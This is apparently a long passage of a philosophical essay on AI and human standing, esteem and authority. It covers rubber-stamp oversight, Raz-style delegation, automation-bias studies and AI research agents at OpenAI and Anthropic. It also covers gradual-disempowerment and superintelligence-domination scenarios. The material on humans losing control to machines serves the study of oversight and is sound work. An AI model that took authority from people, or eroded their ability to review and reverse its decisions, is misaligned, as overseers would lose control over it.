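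This account convincingly explains why "find a hobby" is a poor answer to a 55-year-old trucker, but it supports the status objection less than it might seem to. Most of what Scripter describes is a loss of purpose, which the residue test excludes. Rosa's "freeloaders" have lost standing, but the cause is what other people think of the jobless. Scripter also limits his argument to the transition, when some people have lost their work and many others still have it. The truckers' grandchildren, who never expected to drive a truck, may have nothing to grieve for.

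### Goods that depend on being best

Some losses might outlast the generation that first suffers them. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called a good positional if its value to one person depends on how much of it others have. Being the best at something is the purest case, because only one person can be the best, and nobody can if a machine is better than everyone.

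The Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. He said that even if he became the number one player, there would be an entity he could not beat. Chess players who happily keep competing seem to want to be the best human player, which is still possible when machines play better. Lee apparently wanted to be the best player, human or machine. Neither wish is irrational, so Lee may have lost something even though people still play chess.

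Contest organisers can keep machines out, as they keep motorcycles out of the marathon, but this doesn't work for discoveries. If a machine proves a theorem, a mathematician can still prove it herself without looking at the machine's proof, and she may enjoy doing so. But she can no longer be the first to prove it, or give her colleagues something they lacked. An astronomer searching for comets is in the same position.

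Some people also take pride in belonging to the cleverest species they know of, even if they have never proved a theorem themselves, much as fans take pride in a team they don't play for. Full automation would remove the basis for this pride, and later generations could not recover it by taking up different hobbies.

If machines have no interests, they lose nothing when humans outrank them, so the usual objection to wanting to come first, that one person's gain is another's loss, does not apply. Keeping machines mediocre can still harm people, however. A hospital that turned down a better diagnostic program to protect its doctors' standing could harm its patients. Holding back a machine that only writes sonnets would do much less harm, and a town that chose to do so would be odd but not wicked. Still, the choice would be a matter of taste, because nobody is entitled to be the best and losing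 first place to a machine is no more a wrong than losing it to another person.

### A judge who stops giving reasons

Some people may lose standing even though they keep their jobs. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), argue that technology does not affect inherent dignity and that worries about AI and dignity are mostly about social dignity. But they add that we may fail to honour old people's inherent dignity if we put them in homes where robots look after them, even when the robots make them more comfortable.

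Their main example is the judge. On their account, her special standing depends on her knowledge and professional development, the part her office plays in society, the authority that comes with the role, and the setting. They imagine an appellate judge, Cynthia, who is walking to lunch when a stranger spits near her feet. She is not wearing her robes, and he doesn't know who she is. He has violated her social dignity, because the community has a norm against spitting at people, but he has not lowered her standing as a judge in the way a litigant who spat at her in court would.

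Tamez and Symons accept AI in the courts. They expect AI assistants to find precedents faster than any clerk, summarise complicated cases, counter some of the judge's biases and give legal guidance to people who can't afford a lawyer. They find it hard to imagine a court declining all this. But they think a judge earns respect by weighing what the court should believe and giving reasons for her rulings. They worry that if she leaves the thinking to a program, she may lose the habit of critical thought. She can't explain an opaque program's conclusions, and the program may also anchor her rulings to a single judicial philosophy she didn't choose. People then have less reason to regard her decisions as legitimate, and her standing declines.

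They recommend transparent and explainable systems, training for judges in how AI works, and AI use that supports a judge's reasoning without replacing her judgement or responsibility. These would help, but an explanation is not enough. Suppose a judge signs thirty rulings a day that a program has drafted, and when a lawyer asks her to justify one, she reads the program's explanation aloud. A better system would give her a better explanation to read, but it would still not be her own reason for the ruling. A practical check is whether she could defend the ruling, or find fault with the draft, without the program.

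Formally, the judge still makes every decision and the machine only does the work, but giving reasons is a large part of her work. Ana's clients could use a good translation without knowing why she had chosen each word, whereas a ruling without reasons is defective. If people respect the judge less because she no longer gives reasons, she has no grounds for complaint, since she has stopped doing what they respected her for. What she owes the defendant is a separate question. Tamez and Symons allow that it can be good for some roles to lose dignity. They also expect AI to affect the standing of teachers and doctors, and the check seems to work for them too. A doctor who can say why she disagrees with a diagnostic program, for example, still has the knowledge that her patients respect.

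### Who is wronged, and by whom

The town's residents can therefore lose a good deal even if their incomes are safe and their council remains in charge. Whether anyone wrongs them depends on how the loss happens.

Ana's neighbours don't wrong her when they stop bringing her their letters. They have found a quicker way to read their post, and they were never obliged to keep coming to her. They couldn't owe her admiration either, because esteem is a judgement about what someone has done, and a favourable judgement is worth very little if people have to give it. If the neighbours kept bringing letters out of pity and read the program's version on the way home, Ana would be right to feel insulted when she found out. Her loss is still regrettable, and a kind neighbour might do something about it.

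Contempt wrongs Ana in a way that a loss of admiration does not, because people owe one another basic respect but can't owe one another admiration. A neighbour who calls her a freeloader fails to give her that respect. The machine may be the occasion for his contempt, but he is responsible for it, and he could stop without anyone switching the machine off.

A government can also wrong people by keeping rules that made sense only when there was work. Suppose there are no jobs, but the council still requires every resident without one to report each month and prove that he has been looking. The rule makes thousands of people answer for a failure they could not have avoided, and the council could abolish it at one meeting. Schools would be doing something similar, more slowly, if they kept teaching children that respectable adults have jobs. Rawls's idea of the social bases of self-respect is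 useful here. People can fairly object to public rules that leave them no way of earning esteem, even though no one can claim esteem as a right.

The speed of the change may also wrong people, as Scripter's trucker suggests. Scripter has some sympathy for proposals to slow the development and adoption of AI. Whether the truckers can demand a delay depends on what other people would lose by it. Suppose human drivers cause 20 more deaths a year than the machines would. Waiting nine years to protect the truckers' standing would then lead to 180 more deaths, which the truckers could hardly justify to the victims' families. If the machines were merely a little cheaper, the case for waiting would be much stronger. In either case, the council could consult the truckers and retrain those who wanted it.

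### Where else esteem could go

Most of the regrettable losses would shrink if the residents learned to admire one another for other things. Scripter reports that Carlo Cordasco and Carissa Véliz suggest civic affairs and games. The German retirement study gives some reason for hope, since people felt better once others stopped expecting them to work. Aristocrats admired one another for horsemanship and conversation. So the basis of esteem can change, though nobody has yet tried to change it for a whole population within a few years.

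Defenders of leisure tend to overlook that games, contests and clubs mostly honour people who excel. A bus driver, by contrast, earned her passengers' thanks by turning up and getting them home, even if she was not the best driver in town. If the town had 50 clubs and each honoured its ten best members, at most 500 of its 10,000 adults would be honoured, or one in twenty. Most people would therefore have less esteem than before if the town esteemed excellence instead of usefulness.

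Rawls suggests one way around this. He thought it was enough for each person to belong to at least one group whose members share her interests and appreciate what she does, even if outsiders would find it unimpressive. Members of a village choir, for example, can value each other's singing even if the choir isn't good. Small groups like this could provide far more esteem than contests could, as long as their members don't constantly compare themselves with better performers outside the group.

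The residents can also still be useful in ways that full automation doesn't replace, because it covers only economically useful tasks. A machine can cook a better meal for a widower than his friends can, but part of what matters is that a friend came round. It also matters who brings up a child or keeps a promise to visit. People who did these things used to get less esteem than people with good jobs, and a town without jobs might correct that.

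Governing the town is the largest contribution left, since we are assuming that the residents still make all the decisions. Someone has to find out whether the families by the river want a bridge or a ferry, and discuss it with the people who would lose their view. The residents could share this work widely through juries and committees, and none of them would have to be the best at it. But they would earn esteem only if they really made the decisions. A committee that approved whatever the planning program proposed would be like the judge with her thirty drafts, and the neighbours would soon notice. People whose labour is no longer needed might also find it harder to keep real control.

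## Telling when authority has been handed over

A committee that approves whatever its planning program proposes still has the legal right to refuse, and its members may believe they are in charge because they sign every plan. Their signatures don't show whether the town has delegated only productivity or authority as well, which depends on what the members do with a proposal before they sign it.

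### Influence, power and practical authority

A weather forecast influences what people do by changing what they believe, and anyone may ignore it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defines power, which is harder to ignore, as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. A program that can freeze a bank account has power over the account's owner, whatever she thinks of it.

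Someone has practical authority when other people treat her instructions as settling what they must do. An air traffic controller has it because a pilot turns left when she tells him to, without first working out whether he agrees. A mugger has power without authority, because his victim hands over the wallet only to avoid being shot. People can also treat a fraud's orders as binding, so having practical authority doesn't imply a right to it.

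If a bank's staff treat a program's loan refusals as final, the program has practical authority over them and, through them, power over the applicant. That is enough for authority to have been delegated, even though the program gives the applicant no orders, because it determines whether she gets the loan.

Drivers stop at a red light even when the road is empty. If the light runs on a fixed timer, they are following a decision that traffic engineers made. If a program varies the timing, and nobody has specified whether it should favour buses or cars, the program decides who waits. So it matters how much the people who set up a machine left undecided. When a speed camera sends out fines at a rate fixed by law, very little is left undecided, which may be one reason some participants in the workshops by Woodruff and colleagues were content with automatic fines.

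### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of practical authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought that an authority should serve the people under it by helping them act on reasons they already have. Suppose two neighbours disagree about who should pay for a broken fence, and they ask an arbitrator to settle it. Raz's account then runs as follows:

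1. The arbitrator should base her decision on the reasons that already apply to the neighbours, such as who broke the fence and what they agreed when they built it.
2. Her decision replaces those reasons when the neighbours consider what to do. The loser can't treat her ruling as one more point to weigh against his own view of who broke the fence, because weighing such points was her job.
3. The normal way to justify her authority is to show that the neighbours will probably act better on the reasons they already have if they follow her than if they try to work out the answer themselves.

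It can be sensible to let someone else's decision replace one's own reasons, even though this sounds like blind obedience. Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether 100 patients need an antibiotic. The program is right in 95 cases and the doctor in 85. They disagree in 18 cases, and the program is right in 14 of these and the doctor in four. If she consults the program but follows her own opinion whenever they disagree, she will be right in 85 cases, the same as without the program. If she lets its answer replace hers, she will be right in 95.

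She could do better still if she knew when to trust herself. She would reach 97 if she overruled the program in three of the four cases where it is wrong and in only one of the 14 where it is right.

These three steps don't require the authority to be human, so a reliable program might qualify, though only for some people and some subjects. Raz observed that a government might have authority about the safety of drugs over most people, but not over an expert pharmacologist. Similarly, a navigation program might have authority over a tourist, but not over a taxi driver who has worked in the city for thirty years.

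Raz also set conditions for authority that a machine could fail to meet. He held that an authority's instruction must be, or at least be presented as, somebody's view of what its subjects ought to do. A thermostat has no such view, but a chatbot's advice is at least worded like one, and a hospital could adopt a program's answers as its own. In a 2006 essay, Raz added that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. A program that predicted happy marriages better than any person would not thereby gain authority over whom people marry. It is much less clear which public decisions resemble marriage in this respect.

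### Being right and being in charge

The political philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that fairness, accuracy and efficiency describe how well someone uses power but don't explain why that person should have it. In one of their examples, a friend spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You might manage her money far better than she does, and do it carefully and for her benefit, but you still wouldn't be entitled to take it over. They add that the apartheid government in South Africa was right to enforce a law against murder, although it had no right to govern.

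A defender of Raz could reply that the friend would have good reason to follow your advice. That seems true, but it doesn't entitle you to take her bank card. Raz's account is therefore more convincing as a guide for someone deciding whether to rely on a machine than as a justification for imposing one on them.

People might give a machine the right to decide in some other way. Stone and Mittelstadt are doubtful about consent, because people often don't know that an automated system is judging them, or have nowhere else to go. A defendant can't shop around for a court. They also doubt that reasons everyone could accept would settle the details, such as how many harmless people a court should detain to prevent one crime. They are more hopeful about democratic control in which everyone has equal influence. (Whether rule by a machine would make people inferior even if they had voted for it is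 a separate question.)

Someone who sides with Estlund can still use Raz's idea of replacement to detect authority. The program's answer is advice as long as the doctor weighs it against what she has seen at the bedside, but once she stops doing so, the program has authority over her decisions, whatever the hospital's rules say.

### Five grades of delegation

A hospital could use the same program to manage its waiting list for surgery in any of these ways:

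| Grade of delegation | What happens at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | Surgeons choose the order of operations, and the program books the rooms and sends the letters |
| Advising | The program suggests an order, and a surgeon draws up the list |
| Deciding unless a person objects | The program draws up the list, which takes effect on Friday unless a surgeon changes it |
| Deciding finally | The program's list stands, and nobody at the hospital can change it |
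| Setting the rules or goals | The program settles whether to favour patients in the most pain or those who have waited longest |

When the program carries out tasks or advises, the hospital has handed over work but not authority, at least on paper. It hands over authority when the program's decisions stand unless a person objects, because a patient may then get a date that no one has approved.

The grades measure who decides, not how much the decision matters. Since 2025, an electronic system has called every ball in or out at Wimbledon. Players can't challenge its calls, but few would say it rules them. A program that only advised a general about targets would deserve much closer scrutiny.

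A program can also set the rules without deciding individual cases. If it chose the hospital's priorities and the surgeons applied them, a human being would decide every case, but the program would have shaped the whole list, including the cases the surgeons thought hardest about.

### Signs of the real grade

The level of authority a system has on paper may differ from the level it has in practice. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) distinguish a state's formal authority over a system from its practical power to understand, inspect and contest it. A regulator may order a company to make its system transparent and still be unable to tell whether the company has done so. Engin and colleagues also reject the assumption that a human's formal presence is enough to make a decision accountable.

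One sign of how much authority a program really has is how often people overrule it. If surgeons changed 60 of the program's last 1,000 bookings, they are presumably reading them. If they changed none, either the program is almost perfect or the surgeons aren't checking. To find out which, the hospital could plant mistakes, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners are paying attention. If the surgeons caught 18 of 20 planted mistakes, their right to object would be real, but if they caught only two, the program would in effect be making the final decisions.

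People also need enough time to disagree. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had flagged tests that did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payments. If ProPublica's figure is right, the doctors exercised almost no judgment when they signed. But people at Cigna had drawn up the list, so much of the doctors' authority had passed to those people rather than to the computer.

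A surgeon needs information as well as time to check the program's decisions. If she sees only a patient's number and proposed date, she can't tell whether the date is wrong. She also needs to be able to object without ruining her career. If a manager demands a written defence each time she overrules the program, but never when she agrees with it, agreeing is safer for her even when she thinks the program is mistaken.

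The last thing to check is whether the hospital could undo the arrangement. Suppose the managers wanted to switch the program off, but they had dismissed the clerks who used to draw up the list, only the supplier could read the records, and the contract had six years to run. They could still object to particular bookings, but they would have lost much of their control over the program.

### Research agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

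OpenAI and Anthropic now use their own AI systems to help develop the next ones. OpenAI states in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still "set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system or pause work on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

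By this description, the agents (AI systems that work through a task in many steps) are mostly carrying out tasks. OpenAI's figures partly support this, since people had to step in during over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. But OpenAI also says that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is almost 25 hours of agent work for every eight hours a person works, too much for that person to check by retracing every step. Fortune reports that several teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers who need technical help, because agents now handle much of that work.

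Anthropic uses a stronger word, saying in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. According to gentic.news, Anthropic also compared its best model with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. The model's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

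"Leading" a piece of work could mean several things. A site foreman chooses the order in which to lay the pipes, but the client decided what to build and can stop the job. If Claude leads as a foreman does, Anthropic has delegated a good deal of judgement but still decides what to build. Anthropic would have delegated authority if Claude's choices settled what the company's researchers had to work on, or if Claude chose the aims of the research and nobody reviewed them. We can't tell from the 26% figure which of these is happening. It would help to know how often supervisors reject Claude's plans and how long they spend reading them.

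The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at the company. This suggests that people still review the code, but it also gives the company a reason to let them review less. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself following one of its scenarios for the future, in which efficiency keeps rising while humans keep control of the direction.

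### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. According to MercoPress's *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), its main function was to manage and award all public contracts, with no human involvement in the bidding. Diella would then have made the final decision about who gets public money.

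Diella had less power than the title of minister implied. TechBriefly (2025) called the appointment symbolic, because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18. Semini (2025) reported that Diella's avatar said in a speech to parliament, "I am not here to replace people but to help them". MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the government would not delegate procurement to Diella alone.

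More than a year later, the plans still describe Diella as an assistant. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella will manage a virtual file for each business so that firms no longer have to gather papers for every bid. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes Diella helping citizens to obtain official documents, which was its job before the promotion, and contributing to the procurement reform. The Media and Information Agency's undated notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn. So Diella's known work is carrying out tasks, with some advice to come, and none of these announcements gives it the final say over a contract.

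On 17 November 2026, the public broadcaster reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes Rama as promising that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. This is a retreat from the idea of removing people altogether. But a losing bidder may be able to read every page and still be unable to change the result, so it matters whether an official or court could overturn the award.

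Whoever builds and runs such a system may gain more authority than the system does. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency behind Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. If people at the agency could adjust how the program scored bids, firms might be competing for the favour of officials they never saw.

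### COMPAS in the courts

Since long before chatbots, American courts have used COMPAS, a program meant to advise them by estimating how likely a defendant is to offend again. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

A judge can sincerely obey that rule and still give the score great weight. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) describes Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in jail, but after seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that originally without the scores.

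By the judge's own estimate, then, COMPAS had added six months to the sentence. That is a lot of influence, but it doesn't prove that the program had authority over him, because he seems to have weighed its score with other considerations and was able to change his mind. A judge who gave every high-scoring defendant two years without looking at anything else would have handed his authority to the program.

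Judges do not always defer. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied Kentucky after a law made judges consult a different risk tool when setting bail. The judges changed their practice markedly at first, but gradually returned to their old habits.

Stone and Mittelstadt draw attention to the company behind COMPAS, Northpointe. They argue that using the program transferred to Northpointe some power over detention that had belonged to the state. The company's designers had to choose what to measure and how to turn it into a score, and no voter or judge had appointed them. Even a program that only advises can therefore give authority to somebody new. (What a defendant is owed in such a case is a further question.)

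### How delegated work becomes delegated authority

People can hand over authority without deciding to. A hospital might install a program to advise its doctors and find five years later that the program makes the decisions on the ward.

People may simply start to defer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Ten practice scans came with correct suggestions. For 12 of the next 40, the researchers supplied wrong ones. The table gives the average share of scans that each group assessed correctly:

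| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of them were free to disagree with the system, which was officially only advisory. Yet when its suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group got four out of five scans wrong. The very experienced did better, which suggests that the right to overrule a machine is more useful to people who know the work. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the results show how people handle bad advice, not how often they would receive it.

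Relying on a machine may also wear that knowledge away. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, a centre that switched the program off would have less skilled doctors than before it introduced AI.

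In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines the extreme case of this possibility, in which an AI sincerely acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. People hand it more of their decisions, lose the skill to make them, and then have even more reason to hand over the rest. Eventually, a person who insists on choosing for herself only gets a worse result. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to manage an adult's affairs, except that here the guardianship would cover all of humanity.

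Krook offers an argument but no measurements, and he moves too quickly from "worse results" to "illogical". As Raz points out about marriage, people have good reason to make some choices themselves even if they choose badly. Krook's argument is stronger for a hospital or a ministry, where an official who insists on deciding who gets dialysis, and decides worse than the program would, harms other people to preserve her own independence.

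Competition can have the same effect on people who have lost neither skill nor confidence. Suppose two shipping firms use the same program to choose routes, but one has a manager approve each route, which takes an hour. If customers mind the delay, that firm must drop the check or lose business. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this pressure throughout the economy as AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply. They also expect it between states, because a government that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that doesn't.

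### The loss of bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about what happens when people are no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't run without human work, so they have to keep people alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. We tend to overlook this dependence because we have never lived without it.

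Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. If machines did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and people would lose the influence they have as workers and consumers. A government that taxed AI companies would depend less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil states, whose rulers can live on oil revenue and so need their citizens' consent less. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to shoot, but automated forces would remove that check.

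Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the machines' owners to pay everyone an income, only shifts the burden onto the state. Citizens who once funded their government would now depend on it for income, which would shift leverage from them to the government.

People could hand over authority without any machine seizing power or disobeying anyone. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law meant. Each politician would resemble the committee member who signs whatever the planning program proposes. People might be richer than ever, with less crime and better services, yet have less and less say. In the worst case, the economy might stop supplying what they need to live.

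If this is right, the fully automated town is less stable than it seemed. Its residents handed over only the work, and their complaints about that were fairly weak. But their authority depended partly on being needed, so giving up the work may also have weakened their control over decisions.

### Objections to *Gradual Disempowerment*

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story treats technology as developing by itself while society merely adjusts. In the story, feedback only ever makes matters worse. In Jedlička's view, people who saw they were losing influence would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, and governments would respond in different ways. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people still have to choose to walk through. He thinks even the expectation of very advanced AI could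 cause an upheaval before the AI arrived, which he calls a social singularity.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They grant that people might notice, but argue that this may not be enough, because companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Jedlička is right that they say little about opposing movements. His objection makes a smooth loss of human control less likely, but it doesn't show that control can't be lost, since people can fight back and lose.

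Another objection is that people can keep political power without being economically useful. Pensioners produce little, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. These examples count against any claim that only dependence on human labour keeps governments responsive. But pensioners have working children, and workers expect to grow old themselves. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and police.

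A critic might also say that if each AI system faithfully served its user, people could use these systems to spot the danger and defend their interests. A union could analyse a company's accounts, for example, or a citizen could make sense of a bill. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the systems could all follow the instructions of companies and states while competition drove those companies and states away from what people want. This seems possible, but it depends on how many people control capable systems rather than only living with the results.

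Proposed measurements that could help settle the matter include the share of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. Both would be more informative if they also covered how often people reversed those decisions.

If the danger is real, workers would do better to demand laws protecting their incomes and their control over the machines while people still need their work. After that, like the translators at Ana's bureau, they can no longer use the threat of a strike.

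## Judging the objection when machines rule over people

Suppose the residents of the automated town have lost control of their planning program. It now decides who gets which house, where the roads go and how much each household receives, and it needs no one's approval. Suppose also that it governs well, making fewer mistakes than the council did, favouring no group and never treating anyone harshly. The residents have lost only their standing as people who run their own town. A loss of social dignity is not always wrong, as the chess champion's lost title shows, so the objector needs an argument that this loss is wrong. Political philosophy offers one argument based on freedom and another based on equality.

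### The pets of kind owners

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned that people might never regain control once they had lost it to computers, and would then live only as long as the machines allowed. With luck, he added, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks that even a friendly machine with that much power would leave us unfree. In his view, the many people who take this prospect seriously and ask how to keep the machines friendly are therefore asking the wrong question.

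He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party). For republicans, a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while his master allows it. They call this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used.

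On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A tax office in a working democracy interferes with people but need not dominate them, because they can contest its demands and vote out the government behind it.

Sparrow's argument can be set out as follows:

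1. People are unfree if someone can interfere in their choices at will, even if this never happens.
2. Whoever has power over people can interfere at will unless those people can contest its decisions and stop it when they are not persuaded.
3. Nobody could stop a superintelligence (a machine far cleverer than people at almost everything), because it could outwit any attempt.
4. Therefore people living under a superintelligence would be unfree, however kind it was.

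If making people unfree wrongs them, then whoever put them under such a machine would wrong them, even if they prospered.

A friendly machine might ask people what they want and then do it, as a good civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, but replies that a government must do more than listen. It must also stop when citizens remain unconvinced, and they can overthrow it as a last resort, whereas a superintelligence would listen only because it chose to.

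The objection is harder to make against a machine that is certain never to want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that we would still be at the machine's mercy, because it could harm us if it wanted to, and that we would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm us. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and notes that a machine with a permanently fixed idea of our interests might go badly wrong when our own idea of them differed.

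This standard of freedom may be too strict. A large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you, and a still larger one could take over the courts that protect you from it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, rejects the republican standard partly because nobody can remove every such possibility. He asks instead how great the *risk* of wrongful interference is. By that measure, a machine that was certain to behave well would take away no freedom. But the town's residents could not be certain of that, and if they were wrong, they could not correct the mistake.

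The argument also depends on the third premise, which is about superintelligence. A housing program that the council can easily switch off doesn't dominate anybody, however well it allocates houses. Sparrow struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is coming, and he allows that there could be circumstances in which we should agree to become a machine's pets. He insists only that we would be giving up our freedom.

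### Being ranked below another

The argument from equality doesn't depend on whether the machine might turn against people. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should care most about how people relate to one another. In her view, they should oppose relationships in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others, and try to create a society in which people live together as a democratic community. This ideal is called relational equality.

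In *Rule Over None II* (2014), Niko Kolodny bases the case for democracy on a complaint against being someone else's inferior. A serf has this complaint against his lord even if he is well fed and the lord is gentle. Kolodny argues that people can become inferior by having less power or less authority than someone else, or because others generally give them less consideration for something like their race or ancestry, but he does not include being worse at a job.

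Lazar applies this ideal to computer systems. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. He thinks such power always counts against equality, even when its holder uses it well. Good results may outweigh this objection, but answering it requires that the power serve the right ends, follow proper procedures and be held by people with a right to it. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" questions.

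The question of who should decide came up during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps to trace people's contacts, and the apps worked well only with a Bluetooth system that Google and Apple had developed. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not help human contact tracers. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that even if the companies struck the right balance between privacy and public health, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

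On his view, people can make someone's power over them compatible with equality by authorising it democratically, because they then have power over the person above them. This gives the second argument:

1. People have a claim not to be anyone's inferior.
2. If someone has lasting power over people who have no comparable power in return, they are that someone's inferiors, unless they have authorised the power, set limits to it and can hold its owner to account.
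3. The machine that runs the town has lasting power over the residents, and they cannot limit it, question it or remove it.
4. Therefore the residents are the machine's inferiors and have a complaint, however well it governs.

Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which people can withdraw. If nobody can now remove the machine, the residents' vote for it thirty years ago shows only that the residents of that time wanted it. He adds that people must be able to tell who has authority. Suppose a town's computer secretly picks 100 litter constables and keeps no record. When one of them tells you to pick up a wrapper that you didn't drop, you have no reason to obey, because neither of you can show that she is a constable.

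Both arguments assume that a machine is the kind of thing that can dominate people or outrank them. If it isn't, the arguments may even count in favour of machine rule.

### Why a machine might be nobody's superior

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, accept the ideals of non-domination and equality but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They start from the rule of law, which people value because it protects them from the whims of officials. But officials still have to apply the law. If the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", an officer has to decide what is suspicious, and the courts will often defer to him, so the person he stops is subject to his judgment.

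Pettit thinks such discretion is harmless if people can contest the decision and have good grounds to trust the official, and if citizens have equal influence over the law and it is based on reasons they can all accept. Someone who doesn't like the result has then just had "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram reply that the search is still one person's choice about another, and that the conditions, especially trust, are hard to meet.

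A program that applies fixed rules doesn't make such choices. It has no will, so it can't dominate anyone on Pettit's definition. If its rules are public, people can find out in advance what they must do and plan their lives around it. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks that people living under a superintelligence would fail the test, because they would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs please their owners to get fed. A family waiting for a house might similarly feel obliged to laugh at a housing officer's jokes, but they wouldn't need to flatter a program that allocates houses by a points table, because it has no moods.

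Automation can also support equality. An official who twists the law for his own ends claims more power than other citizens have. A badly designed program may interpret a law unreasonably, but it can't act in bad faith, since it has no ends of its own. Kolodny sees an advantage in having many laws made by people who are now dead, because we have no continuing social relationship with them and so they can't be our superiors. He also notes that some procedures make people equal by giving none of them any influence, as when a lottery decides who is drafted into the army. Sparks and Jayaram see the same attraction in a program that applies the law.

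They consider the objection that a program is only a tool of whoever installed it. They concede that this is true of a bank's loan program if customers cannot contest its decisions and had no say in its rules. Even so, people may be better off under rules fixed in advance than under an official who can favour or punish them individually. They require more of government programs: elected representatives or their delegates should install the program, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should use only factors that everyone can accept.

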